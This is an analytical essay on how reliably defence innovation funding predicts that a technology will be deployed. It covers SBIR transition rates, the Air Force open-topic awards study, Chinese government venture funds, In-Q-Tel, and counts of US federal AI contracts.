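The Charles River figures come from *Assessing the Effectiveness of Defense-Sponsored Innovation Programs* (Bresler and Bresler, 2023), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. Bresler and Bresler searched millions of contract and subcontract records for 4,703 firms that had received at least $50,000 in defence SBIR or STTR money between fiscal years 2012 and 2021. They applied three definitions of transition, each broader than the last. They said the two broader definitions gave the programme too much credit, and advised readers to rely mainly on the marked Phase III contracts. They have a stake in the subject, since their company helps the department find new suppliers and has itself done work with SBIR money.

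The National Academies committee counted a later award only if it came from outside the two programmes and was worth at least $1.5 million. That minimum was more than a Phase II award in those years and about the median for Phase III contracts in public data. It excludes trivial sales, but also the small first orders a military office might place to try out new software.

The third study, *Innovation transition success* (Ryan, Cox and colleagues, 2022), followed Air Force Phase II projects with closed contracts from fiscal years 2015 to 2018. It found that 8.8 percent moved to Phase III, an often-quoted figure drawn partly from Blake's (2020) master's thesis, *Determinants of Small Business Innovation Research Performance*. Acquisition Talk's *Data on tech transition success to SBIR Phase III* puts the sample at 443 projects, but the abstract gives 433. The discrepancy hardly matters, because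 8.8 percent of either sample is about 38 or 39 projects.

| Study | Followed | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Air Force Phase II projects | Move to Phase III | 8.8% |
| Bresler and Bresler | Defence SBIR firms | A marked Phase III contract | 16% |
| Bresler and Bresler | The same firms | That, or any other later defence contract | 58% |
| Bresler and Bresler | The same firms | That, or a defence subcontract | 63% |
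| National Academies | Defence SBIR firms | $1.5 million or more from any federal agency | 63% |

The two rates of 63 percent match by coincidence. One includes defence contracts and subcontracts of any size, and the other includes only large awards, but from every federal agency.

Most of the later money was for research. The committee found that 85 percent of SBIR firms that later won other Defense Department funding won it through research contracts, and only 15 percent of firms received procurement contracts, which buy goods or services for use. The review's wording leaves unclear whether the 15 percent refers to all SBIR firms or only to those with later defense funding. If it refers only to the latter, between 5 and 9 percent of all SBIR firms sold the department something other than research. So the 63 percent shows mainly that SBIR firms keep doing business with the government.

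The committee points out that a second research contract does not mean a project has failed, because defence technology takes a long time to mature. It cites an estimate that taking even a component from an early laboratory result to a demonstrated prototype requires about five years and $20 million, far more than one SBIR award provides. Software like Saltmarsh's may need much less. But another research contract is poor evidence for a forecast that a technology will be in use within two or three years.

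### How 9 percent and 16 percent fit together

The rates for projects and for firms differ less than they appear to, because a firm with several projects has several chances to win a Phase III contract and needs only one to count as a success.

According to the National Academies, 3,807 firms received 13,484 defence Phase II awards between fiscal years 2012 and 2023. About half of the firms had one award, 19 percent had two, and the rest averaged nine. As a rough estimate, if every award had an independent 8.8 percent chance of leading to Phase III, about 900 firms would succeed at least once. That is 15 percent of the 6,093 firms in the programme, close to Bresler and Bresler's 16 percent. The match is partly luck, because the calculation applies an Air Force rate to the whole department and slightly overstates the success of firms with many awards. Still, the two studies are compatible,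 and the lower rate is the better estimate for a single product.

Both rates are probably too low for mature projects. Phase III has no deadline, and a firm that won its first award in 2021 had almost no time to reach it before Bresler and Bresler's data ended. Missing codes lower their rate further, though it is hard to say by how much. An eventual rate of 10 to 20 percent for a Phase II project seems more plausible than 60 percent. Phase III work can also be more research, so the share of projects that reaches operational use must be lower.

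### Do the most heavily funded firms deliver less?

Critics have long complained of "SBIR mills", firms that depend on research awards and seldom sell a product. GAO reported as early as 1992 that frequent winners commercialised their work less often than other firms. Bresler and Bresler similarly concluded from the 25 firms with the most Phase I and II funding that the companies with the largest share of the money "are among the least likely to transition their technologies". Those 25 firms together received $2.3 billion, or 18 percent of the total.

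Their own tables do not support it.

| Fiscal years 2012 to 2021 | 25 most-funded firms | All 4,703 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Won at least one marked Phase III contract | 100% | 16% |
| Earned more from Phase III than from Phases I and II | 20% | 6% |
| The same, adding other direct defence contracts | 48% | 29% |
| The same, adding subcontracts as well | 52% | 36% |
| Phase III dollars for each Phase I and II dollar | $0.75 | $0.78 |

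According to the paper's text, four top firms earned more from Phase III, but the company figures show five, which gives the 20 percent here. On every measure that counts firms, the heavily funded group did better than the programme as a whole.

Counting the firms that won at least one Phase III contract favours the top 25, though, because firms with more projects have more chances to win. If each project had a 2 percent chance of a Phase III contract, a firm with 100 projects would have an 87 percent chance of winning at least one, against 4 percent for a firm with two. Comparing Phase III dollars with SBIR dollars is fairer, and by that measure the top 25 firms were about average. Even this result depends heavily on Progeny Systems, which earned half of the group's Phase III money. The other 24 received only 39 cents for each SBIR dollar, and the median firm in the group received 15 cents.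 Excluding only Progeny is unfair to the group, however, since the rest of the programme must have had a few very large winners too. The evidence best fits Bresler and Bresler's milder claim that SBIR funding had no consistent relationship with later deliveries.

A National Academies committee reached nearly the opposite conclusion about frequent winners. It compared defence SBIR firms with more than 34,000 others that had done federal research without a defence SBIR award. The SBIR firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to win other defence contracts and 28 points more likely to win defence research contracts. The gains were modest for firms with one or two Phase I awards and marked for those with five or more.

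The committee describes this as correlation, with good reason. Many of the comparison firms may have worked for health or agriculture agencies and had little to sell to the military. The SBIR firms were also younger, and more likely to hold patents and raise private money. The statistical model adjusts for stable differences between firms, but it can't fully separate the effect of a fifth award from the growth that helped a firm win it. A firm with many awards also has more chances of a later contract, so some jump would appear even if its individual projects were no better than other firms' projects.

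Another comparison in the review follows individual awards, which avoids the problem of extra chances. The National Academies looked at firms with more than 50 Phase I awards in five years, of which there were only 8 to 19 in any year. From fiscal year 2012 to 2018, about 60 percent of these firms' Phase I awards led to Phase II, compared with 45 to 50 percent for other firms. This is the best evidence in favour of the frequent winners, but it stops at Phase II, which SBIR also funds. Firms that write good proposals would do well at both stages whether or not anyone wanted the product. At least one part of the department removes company names before reviewing proposals, which rules out favouritism there, but better proposal writing could still explain the result.

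The committee also found that these firms were more likely to attract private investment and win procurement contracts than firms that won awards less often. Those results are based on counts of firms, so they have the same weakness as the jump at five awards.

The Air Force study followed projects through to Phase III and found that experience didn't help. In the passage that Acquisition Talk quotes, firms with an average of five government contracts did better than those with 73 or more, and firms with up to 31 employees had a success rate 2.6 percent higher than larger ones. The differences rest on very few cases. If the 2.6 means percentage points, the gap is about six projects between two groups of about 215 each, which chance could easily produce. Acquisition Talk also suggests that successful small firms may leave the programme while those that depend on awards stay, so a study covering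 a short period would make experience look worse than it is.

Neither side has shown that a frequent winner's next project is much more or less likely to reach users than a newcomer's. But a firm with many awards will probably still hold defence contracts in a few years. If Saltmarsh had won 60 awards, a forecaster could be fairly confident that the Navy would be paying it for something, but not that the Navy would be using its boat detector.

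### What a rising number of awards means

Across the whole field, too, a rise in defence SBIR awards for AI does not necessarily mean that deployment is coming, because the number of awards depends on more than demand. Agencies must set aside a fixed percentage of their outside research budgets for SBIR, so total funding rises with those budgets even if no military office wants more of the products. AI's share of the awards is therefore more informative than the number of AI awards.

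Changes in how agencies make awards can also affect how many firms receive them and how often they lead to later ones. In 2018 the Air Force began using open topics, which let firms propose their own ideas, and it issued many small Phase I awards under them. In Bresler and Bresler's data, the number of firms receiving defence awards rose from 1,660 in fiscal year 2018 to 2,276 in 2020, a 37 percent increase. Meanwhile, the share of Phase I awards that led to Phase II fell below 30 percent for most firms. The committee warned that the pandemic and the shorter time for observing the more recent awards may explain part of that fall. Even so, a forecaster who applied the earlier success rate to the new awards would have overestimated how many would lead to Phase II.

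Dollar totals are safer to compare across studies than award counts. Bresler and Bresler counted 52,746 awards in ten years, while the National Academies counted 34,704 in twelve. The larger count is a sum of yearly counts, so an award with payments in three years probably appears three times. The studies' dollar totals are much closer, at $13.1 billion for fiscal years 2012 to 2021 and $13.5 billion for 2012 to 2020.

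Progress between phases is a better indicator than the volume of awards. But Small Business Administration officials told GAO that agencies' budgets and attitudes to risk often constrain the move from Phase I to Phase II, so a year with few Phase II awards may mean only that money was short. A contract from outside the programme is better evidence, especially if it buys a product instead of more research, because a military office has given up something else to pay for it.

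### The gap of 2025 and 2026

The programme's legal authority lapsed for just over half of fiscal year 2026, until April 2026. The lapse does not affect these results, because their data end in 2023 or earlier, but it will affect any update to them. Corbeels (2026), in *SBA Innovation Office Faces June 2026 Budget Hearing*, reported that it held up $1.2 billion in awards at the National Institutes of Health alone, though the outlet is a weak source.

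The gap in new awards probably lasted longer than the gap in authority, because agencies also had to invite and review new proposals. In fiscal year 2023, the Defense Department made only 61 percent of its awards on conventional topics, where the agency defines the problem, within 180 days of the deadline for proposals. At that pace, many firms that applied in May 2026 would still have been waiting in November. The Air Force Research Laboratory, however, was awarding contracts again by the end of June, according to Host (2026) in *What SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Means for AFRL Contracts*. Host dates the renewal to March, perhaps because Congress had passed the law by then.

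The missing months will distort rates as well as totals. Firms that finished Phase I in 2025 had to wait for Phase II, so a study with a fixed two-year window will count some of them as failures. A simple remedy is to allow at least six and a half extra months for firms whose Phase II decision fell within the lapse. Phase III draws on other funds and may have continued, which would make the ratio of Phase III to earlier awards look unusually high for fiscal year 2026.

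## Does an award add information? A natural experiment and matched company data

Researchers compared firms that won awards from one Air Force programme with similar firms that applied and lost, a comparison that In-Q-Tel and DIU do not publish. They found that winning a competition open to any idea raised a new firm's chance of a later defence contract by about 11 percentage points, while winning one on a topic the Air Force had specified brought no measurable benefit. Chinese data also link government money to the later growth of AI firms, but it is much less clear whether the money caused the growth.

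### Selection and treatment

Suppose that 100 small firms make boat-detection software and that 20 percent of them would reach a production contract without help. DIU backs ten, including Saltmarsh, and four of the ten reach production. If selection explains the result, DIU found ten firms that already had a 40 percent chance. If treatment explains it, DIU picked ten average firms, and its money, advice or introductions doubled their chances.

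A forecaster who sees that DIU has backed Saltmarsh should put its chance of success at 40 percent under either explanation, selection or treatment. A policymaker deciding whether to keep DIU needs to know which explanation is right. If DIU is closed, the Navy would lose nothing under pure selection, because the same four firms would have succeeded anyway, but it would lose two of the four successes under pure treatment.

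The cause can still matter to a forecaster, because selection is useful only if the funder knows something the public does not. It also matters when a programme changes. If DIU doubled its number of agreements, it would have to accept weaker firms, and a success rate that came from selection would fall back towards 20 percent. A rate that came from treatment could stay the same, as long as each firm still got the same help.

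### Firms just above and just below the line

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) used the names and scores of losing applicants, from Air Force records that outsiders never see. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the study in 2025. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the research.

From May 2018, the Air Force ran open SBIR topics alongside conventional ones, which describe the wanted product in detail, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. A conventional Phase I award paid about $150,000 for nine months of work, while an open one paid about $50,000 for three months. In those three months, the firm had to show that its product was feasible and that someone in the Air Force might want it.

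In both kinds of competition, three evaluators independently scored the technology, the team and the commercial prospects. The Air Force added up the scores and funded the highest-scoring proposals until the money ran out. Howell and colleagues numbered the applicants outwards from the funding cutoff, so the weakest winner in each competition had rank 1 and the strongest loser had rank −1.

Firms that narrowly win or narrowly lose an award form a natural experiment, where events outside a researcher's control split similar firms into two groups almost by chance. With a slightly larger program budget, the strongest loser would have won. If the narrow winners later do much better than the narrow losers, the award itself is the likely reason.

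The comparison is valid only if evaluators could not push favourites over the line, and it looks unlikely that they could. About 81 percent of applicants had at least one score that belonged on the other side, so a single evaluator could rarely decide the result. Applicants also did not bunch just above the line. Firms on each side looked alike before the award. Of 22 comparisons of age, size, earlier contracts and similar traits, only one showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce.

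The main analysis covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an SBIR award. It follows them until January 2023, at least 37 months after the last award, and gives the most weight to firms near the award cutoff.

| Outcome after the decision | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
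| Defence contract outside SBIR, above $50,000 | +11.4 points | −8.6 points, not significant | 16.6% |
| Venture capital | +11.8 points | −0.6 points, not significant | 9.2% |
| Patent | +8.9 points | −8.7 points, weak evidence | 11.2% |
| At least two further SBIR awards | −0.7 points | +9.3 points, weak evidence | 3.1% |

The 11.4-point gain in defence contracts equals 69 percent of the average, but the estimate is imprecise. The reported significance level implies a plausible range of roughly 2 to 21 points. Among the 811 firms in the two ranks nearest the line on each side, the gain was about 9 points. Howell and colleagues also report a 20-point gap between open and conventional awards, but that gap is a poor guide to the value of an open award because it includes the 8.6-point fall among conventional winners, which may be chance.

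About half of open applicants won. If the 16.6 percent average held for them alone, then as a rough estimate, 11 percent of losers and 23 percent of winners would have gone on to a defence contract. An open award would therefore double the estimate for Saltmarsh, provided the forecaster already knew it had applied.

The award is less informative about established suppliers. In a larger sample of 21,365 proposals going back to 2003, which includes many experienced contractors, an open win added about 7 percentage points to an average of 48 percent.

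### Why a small award could matter so much

The evaluators' scores were poor predictors of later contracts. Firms that won easily did about as well afterwards as firms that barely won, and clear losers did about as well as near misses. The share of firms with later contracts jumped at the award cutoff, but it should have risen steadily with rank if the evaluators had been good at spotting future suppliers. In the open programme, an award therefore seems to predict later contracts mostly because winning it helps a firm get them.

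A $50,000 award pays for very little engineering. Howell and colleagues think it matters because it gives a firm a chance to show that its product is useful to the military and then take that evidence to other buyers. About half of the winners' later contracts came from outside the Air Force. Investors may also have anticipated Phase II awards, which average about $830,000.

Applicants to open competitions were also smaller and four times as likely to have already raised venture capital, which might have made them better placed to use an award. But among 507 firms that had applied for conventional topics before trying an open one, winning the open award still raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points, so new kinds of applicant cannot be the whole explanation. Under strict assumptions about hidden differences between applicants, the gap between open and conventional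 awards could shrink by about half.

There is no separate estimate for AI. The nearest result is for firms outside the aerospace and defence industry, where an open win added about 12 points, compared with 7 in the full sample. Most AI software also has civilian buyers, so the AI effect may be closer to 12 points than 7. But the data cover only the first two years of open topics, when few firms held such awards. Congress has since required every part of the department with an SBIR programme to run open topics, and an award that many more firms hold may impress buyers less.

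### What the null result says about prediction

In the main sample, the conventional estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit of up to about 7 points. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of −2 points, with a plausible range from about −4.5 to +0.5, so any benefit must be very small.

This means that a firm that narrowly won a conventional award did no better than one that narrowly lost. Winners may still often get defence contracts. For example, Ascendant Engineering Solutions won a conventional award in September 2016 to work on gimbals, the pivoting mounts that hold cameras steady, and seventeen months later the Air Force gave it a $7.5 million contract for gimbals. The null result suggests that firms like Ascendant would have done about as well without the award.

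Phase II shows more clearly that an award can predict later contracts without having a detectable effect on them. Among applicants for conventional Phase II awards, 59 percent had a defence contract outside SBIR within two years, and winning made no detectable difference. A forecast of 59 percent would have been about right for winners and losers alike, but the losers' names are secret. The award is useful to a forecaster because it publicly identifies a firm that was far enough along to apply.

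Even that may already be known, since about 46 percent of these applicants held a defence contract before they applied, and anyone can look up those contracts. The 20-point advantage that the National Academies found for SBIR firms over other federal research firms may also come from which firms apply, since those that apply to the Defense Department already want to sell to it.

A conventional award does predict more SBIR awards. The 9.3-point gain in the table is three times the average, but the estimate is shaky, and the gain is about 3 points in the larger sample. This gives some support to critics of "SBIR mills", because winning once seems to help a firm win again without helping it sell anything.

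Forecasters should therefore separate open-topic awards from conventional ones, which they can do by reading the topic. Open topics produced 31 percent of defence SBIR awards in fiscal years 2019 to 2021. If conventional awards add nothing and open ones add 11 points, an analyst who combined them would find an average gain of only 3 or 4 points and might dismiss both.

### A contract for the firm

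Howell and colleagues call their main outcome adoption of the technology, but they match awards to later contracts by firm, as the SBIR tracing studies do, so the later contract may not be for the product that won the award. They defend the measure by pointing out that the military can use an SBIR technology only through a contract outside the programme. But a firm can hold such a contract without having a product in use, and the smallest contract that counts, $50,000, is no larger than the open award.

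One of their examples shows how loosely an award can be linked to a later contract. Aevum, which designs drone-launched rockets, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. The award's three-month study is unlikely to have persuaded a buyer within two months, so talks about the launch contract may well have begun earlier. The case counts as a success for the award, but it would have given a forecaster at most two months' warning.

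Unless every extra contract led to operational use, the chance of such use must have risen by less than 11.4 percentage points, but nobody has measured the actual increase.

### Chinese government venture funds

China offers far more data on AI firms, but no record of near misses. For *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) assembled investment records from 2000 to 2023 for 1,863 government venture funds. National and local governments set up these funds with tax revenue, land sales and money from state-owned firms and banks. Most of the money reaches companies through other funds, so the researchers traced it through up to four layers of ownership.

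They traced $184 billion to 9,623 AI firms. They used a broad definition of AI, counting any firm whose official business description includes a term such as "big data" or "automation", and about 1.4 million Chinese firms meet it. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from Stanford University's SCCEI, mistakenly says all 1.4 million received government money, when fewer than one in a hundred did.

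Private funds also invested in 4,115 of the 9,623 firms, and the government invested first in about 71 percent of those 4,115. This figure leaves out every firm in which only one kind of fund invested, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that government investment is a leading indicator of private investment.

In the study, 6,679 AI firms got government money before any private money, and 53 percent of them later attracted a private fund. The other 47 percent were false positives, although some recent cases may still find an investor. The government had invested first in only 27 to 33 percent of the 10,641 AI firms with private venture money, depending on which of the study's published figures one uses. Anyone who waited for a government fund to invest first would therefore have missed at least two-thirds of the firms that private investors backed.

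### Foresight, certification or subsidy

Private money could follow government money for several reasons. Officials may have foresight and pick firms that would have attracted investors anyway. Their choice may act as certification, persuading investors that a firm is sound or has official favour. Or the money may be a subsidy that helps the firm grow until investors notice it. Foresight is a selection effect, while certification and subsidy are treatment effects.

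The order of investment doesn't show which explanation is right, because government funds may invest first for other reasons. Their rules often require them to invest locally, and some rules direct them to firms at a particular stage. Private funds cluster on the rich coast, and several poorer provinces have almost none, so a government fund will often be the first investor in those provinces.

A better test of whether the government's choice matters apart from its money compares government funds that chose a firm themselves with those that invested through another fund. Compared with indirect investment by a fund from outside the firm's province, direct investment by a local fund raised the chance of later private investment by 21 percentage points, while indirect investment by a local fund raised it by 7. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors respond more to the government's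 explicit choice than to its money.

That favours certification but doesn't rule out subsidy, because the comparison adjusts for a firm's age and province but not for the size of the investment. Across all industries, direct deals made up 18 percent of government transactions and 27 percent of the money, so the average direct deal was about 1.7 times as large as an indirect one. Some of the apparent effect of being chosen could therefore come from getting more money.

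A direct local investment also added more for firms that had produced little software (23 points) than for firms with a longer record (14 points). Either certification or subsidy would produce this pattern, because an official endorsement is most useful when investors have little else to go on, and a weak firm needs the money more.

The best evidence for foresight is that local funds backed firms that later did better. Firms with a local government investor had produced no more software beforehand than firms whose government money came from elsewhere, but by 2023 they had registered about two more products each, on an average of almost 20. Local officials may have known which firms were promising. They may also have known their own plans, since a city that intends to buy traffic cameras can invest in a camera firm and then become its customer. Knowing those plans would help an outside forecaster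 even if the officials were not good at judging technology.

Certification fits the evidence best, though the other explanations probably play a part too. Testing this properly would require data on firms that government funds narrowly rejected. For now, a direct investment deserves more weight than an indirect one, especially when little else is known about the firm.

### Faster growth from a smaller base

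The same study found that software output grew faster after government investment than after private investment. Relative to firms with no venture money, government-backed firms had extra growth of about 530 percent by 2023, and privately backed firms about 410 percent.

The same gain is a larger percentage for a firm that starts with fewer products. Government funds chose firms with about one more software product than unfunded firms, while private funds chose firms with about three more. After adjusting for age and earlier output, government-backed firms had registered 6.3 more products than unfunded firms by the end of 2023, and privately backed firms had registered 14.4 more. Forecasters should therefore still give more weight to private funding when predicting which firms will have the most products.

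Neither result concerns use by the government. A registered product may have no users, and many of these firms sell only to shops or factories. Chinese military tenders are more direct evidence of security uses. The number of investments may also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Local governments set up an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018 but have averaged 115 a year since 2019, mainly because the economy slowed and rules tightened.

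### In-Q-Tel's forty dollars

In-Q-Tel makes a similar claim about private investors. It told German that for each dollar it puts into a company, commercial venture funds can usually be expected to put in about $40.

The ratio depends heavily on how much In-Q-Tel invests. If In-Q-Tel contributes $1 million to a company and private funds contribute $40 million, the ratio is 40 to 1. If In-Q-Tel contributes $2 million and private funds still contribute $40 million, the ratio falls to 20 to 1. In-Q-Tel now plans fewer and larger investments, so its ratio may fall even if its endorsement means as much as before. The ratio also doesn't show how much the private funds would have invested without In-Q-Tel.

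In-Q-Tel's choice of companies may carry private information. Paul Kwan of General Catalyst, a large venture fund that has invested alongside In-Q-Tel several times, told German that In-Q-Tel vets technology far more intensely than ordinary investors do and that its vetting works as a "stamp of approval". Kwan is a satisfied partner, so his view is not neutral, but such vetting could uncover things missing from a company's public record.

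In-Q-Tel had also invested in 32 of the companies on the 2025 NatSec 100, a list of the fastest-growing defence start-ups with venture backing. No other fund had invested in nearly as many. But the list includes only companies that had already grown quickly. The 32 are only about 4 percent of the more than 800 companies In-Q-Tel has backed, and the other 68 on the list grew quickly without its investment.

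Bounce Imaging shows why single cases cannot settle the question. It makes a ball covered with cameras that soldiers can throw into a room before entering. The company had about ten employees and $1 million a year in business, and about 100 police agencies were trying its product. In-Q-Tel invested in 2018, and work with the Defense Department followed. By 2025 the company expected $15 million in business that year and nearly 1,000 of its systems in the department. The product existed before the investment, so introductions to military users may have caused the growth. In-Q-Tel may equally have noticed a good product that special forces would have found a year later.

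The Air Force experiment is better evidence that private investors follow the government, because it compares winners with firms that nearly won. An open award more than doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. The Air Force later offered to match private money in Phase II, which gave investors an extra reason to invest, but most of the effect remained when Howell and colleagues excluded matched investments.

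### Police contracts and commercial software

Government purchases can also help a firm by giving it data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies Chinese police forces that hired facial-recognition firms to analyse street-camera footage. In a 2018 contract, police in Heilongjiang province ordered a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm with access to such images can train its software on them and then sell a version to shops.

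The researchers searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found that 1,095 of 7,837 facial-recognition firms had won at least one. The winners were already stronger than the other firms. On average they had four times as much capital and were more than four years older. They had also registered about 23 software products before their first contract, while the other firms registered about 15 in the whole period. Much of what a contract reveals about a firm was therefore already in the company registers.

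To account for this selection, the study compares only firms that won police contracts. Some worked first for a police force in an area with many surveillance cameras per resident, and others for one in an area with few. Three years later, the firms that started in camera-rich areas had gained 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20 percent on their earlier level. They had also gained 2.9 more products for government use.

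The gain in the comparison group is just as interesting for a forecaster. These firms, in camera-poor areas, also added about 5.8 commercial products in the three years after their contract, adjusted for the general trend. Most of the increase therefore followed police contracts regardless of how many cameras the area had, and more cameras added a smaller amount. Only that smaller amount comes from a careful causal design. Both figures are approximate because the computer model that sorted the products by customer was right about 72 percent of the time.

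Camera-rich police forces also hired firms with more capital and more past products. The two groups of firms had been growing at similar rates before their contracts, and adjusting for age, capital and past output hardly changed the result. The researchers also argue in a footnote that selection is an unlikely explanation because firms in camera-rich areas had less capital than the others, but their summary table shows that they had more.

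Bombardini (2021), discussing an earlier draft in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, proposed a rival explanation, that police forces that rely heavily on cameras may be better at picking firms that will grow. Adjusting for past output cannot rule this out, because police may have seen something in a demonstration that does not appear in company registers. If she is right, the study overstates the value of government data, which would matter to a policymaker. A forecaster could still treat a contract from an expert buyer as a sign of growth.

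Some of that information may be available before the contract. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local unrest leads Chinese authorities to buy more facial-recognition AI. A forecaster who follows reports of protests may therefore expect the purchase before it is recorded, and would learn less from the contract than someone who watches only procurement.

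## Counting AI contracts in the United States and China

Forecasters who want to follow a whole field, not just one firm, often count its contracts. These counts suggest that the American government and the Chinese military are both buying more AI, but they show little about how much of it they use. In one American series of three studies, the money agencies had obligated for AI rose from $261 million to $7.2 billion, but fell from 74 to 8 percent of the contracts' potential value. Chinese military tenders often describe the intended use in detail, but do not show whether a unit received the product.

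### Three ways to find AI in spending records

The industry codes in American contract records do not separate AI from other software or research, so analysts have to identify AI contracts another way. The simplest is to search contract descriptions for words such as "artificial intelligence". This takes little effort, is easy to repeat, and can turn up suppliers the analyst had never heard of.

A keyword search can also miss very large purchases. In 2020 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center gave the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year contract worth $800 million, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report*. Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government* (2022) searched five years of federal contracts for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found none worth more than $192 million. The description of the Booz Allen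 contract may have used other words, or the records may have listed it as a series of smaller orders.

The same search seems to have returned contracts unrelated to AI, probably because it matched suppliers' names. The three most frequent suppliers were AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences, and AI Solutions alone held at least 66 of the 474 contracts in the main industry category.

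Analysts can instead search for contracts using a list of AI companies and products. CSET tried this with data from Govini, a commercial data company, and found 54 contracts with DataRobot as the supplier and 827 that mentioned Microsoft's Azure platform in the title or description. This method finds purchases whose descriptions never mention AI, and it can follow one product for years. But a list drawn up in 2023 leaves out every firm founded since, and some matches will not involve AI, since an agency may use Azure only to store files.

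Missing contract amounts can also distort comparisons between agencies. The Defense Department had about 36 of the DataRobot contracts and the Department of Homeland Security about 18, yet Homeland Security reported spending seven times as much. Since the Defense Department left the amount blank more often, the gap may reflect differences in record-keeping more than differences in how much the agencies relied on the product.

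Budget documents can signal AI deployment earlier than contracts do. Bloomberg Government, a data service, searched the Pentagon's research budget request for fiscal year 2021 and found 305 unclassified programmes that mentioned AI or machine learning. They totalled $5.0 billion, about six times the Pentagon's own figure of $841 million. According to Stanford HAI, the larger figure may include non-AI costs, such as the drones in a programme to put AI on drones. Judging by their names, only two of the five largest programmes, Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, were mainly about AI. These two accounted for 37 percent of the money requested for the five.

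A budget search also misses classified programmes, and this one covered only research, development and testing. If a command had bought Saltmarsh's boat-detection software from its operating budget, the search would not have found it.

### How relabelling inflates a count

Relabelling happens when a buyer or seller starts to describe an existing kind of product as AI. Suppose the Navy's 2021 contract with Saltmarsh was for "maritime image analysis", and the 2025 renewal is for "AI-enabled maritime analysis". A keyword count rises from zero to one, although the analysts still use the same software.

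Changes in how contracts are described could have a large effect on the number of AI contracts counted across a whole market. If agencies sign 1,000 contracts a year for software that contains machine learning, and the share of descriptions that mention AI rises from 10 to 40 percent, the count of AI contracts rises from 100 to 400 with no additional purchases. Sellers have a reason to encourage this, and Stanford HAI warns that vendors may add AI keywords to their applications even when AI is a small part of the product.

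Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) partly addresses this problem by counting only the obligations made after AI first appears in an award. This keeps the early years of a long contract out of the total if the supplier added AI later. However, the method does not distinguish between adding AI to the work and adding the term to the contract. If the Navy merely inserted "AI" into Saltmarsh's contract in its fourth year, the method would record AI spending as starting then.

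None of the American counts described here measures how much of the growth comes from relabelling. Researchers could estimate this by taking products that agencies have renewed for many years and checking how often the description changed while the product stayed the same. Searches for a product name, such as DataRobot, are less affected by relabelling because the name did not change when AI became fashionable.

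### Four totals for American AI contracts

The choice of method affects the total so much that figures from different sources should not go on the same chart. The table includes the latest count in the series that began with the 2022 article, by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*

| Source | What it counts | Period | Contract spending |
|---|---|---|---|
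| CSET, with Govini | Contracts that explicitly mention AI or machine learning | 2005 to early 2023 | $0.54 billion |
| Stanford HAI, 2021 | Transactions matching any of more than 100 keywords | Fiscal years 2001 to 2020 | $6.8 billion |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 | Obligations after AI first appears in an award | 2013 to 2024 | $3.9 billion |
| Denford and colleagues | New contracts with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion |

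The estimates cover different periods, but that does not explain the gaps between them. For 2020 alone, the count based on more than 100 keywords is $1.8 billion, while the running totals in Stanford's 2026 report imply about $0.47 billion.

The sources also disagree about the trend. In Stanford's 2026 figures, yearly contract spending was about $0.70 billion in 2021, slightly less in 2022 and 2023, and about $0.69 billion in 2024. Denford and colleagues found an elevenfold rise between their second and third studies. Both could be right if most of that rise came in 2025 and early 2026, after Stanford's data end, but otherwise one of the methods is very inaccurate.

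Stanford's $20.5 billion total for American public investment in AI needs careful reading because research grants make up 78 percent of it. Prototype agreements, which are closer to deployment, account for only $650 million. The median AI contract was about $150,000 and the average about $1.2 million, so a few large awards can produce most of a year's growth.

### From $261 million to $7.2 billion

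All three articles in the series use contract data from Leadership Connect, a commercial provider. The second, *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), separated obligations from potential value, also called the ceiling. The 2026 article compares all three batches of contracts, but the batches cover very different lengths of time, so the table below adds yearly averages.

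| | 2022 study | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | October 2016 to January 2022 | January 2022 to September 2023 | September 2023 to March 2026 |
| Contracts | 472 | 489 | 1,743 |
| Obligated | $261 million | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value | $355 million | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |
| Share obligated | 74% | 15% | 8% |
| Contracts per year | 90 | 293 | 697 |
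| Obligated per year | $50 million | $405 million | $2.9 billion |
| Potential value per year | $68 million | $2.7 billion | $37 billion |

Uncorrected obligations per year rose about eightfold between the first two studies and about sevenfold between the next two, while the number of contracts per year rose 3.3-fold and then 2.4-fold. On these figures, spending grew very fast throughout. Total uncorrected obligations rose 2.6-fold and then almost 11-fold, but the apparent surge after 2023 comes largely from comparing a 20-month period with a 30-month one.

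Even the correction is uncertain, because the articles date the periods differently. According to Larson and colleagues, the first batch covered the five years to August 2022 and the second covered only the following year. With those dates, yearly obligations grew 13-fold and then about fourfold.

The share obligated fell, at least in the 2024 study, because the study included 226 contracts with ceilings of $15 million each and 25 with ceilings of $30 million each, on which agencies had obligated no money. Those 251 contracts made up about half of the new awards and had a combined ceiling of $4.14 billion, or 91 percent of the total potential value. Larson and colleagues suggest that officials had set the ceilings at the highest value they were authorised to sign and planned to place orders later.

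So many identical ceilings may also mean that agencies planned to let many firms compete for the same work. Adding the ceilings together would then count one planned purchase many times. If 226 firms were competing for a single $15 million order, potential spending would add up to $3.4 billion.

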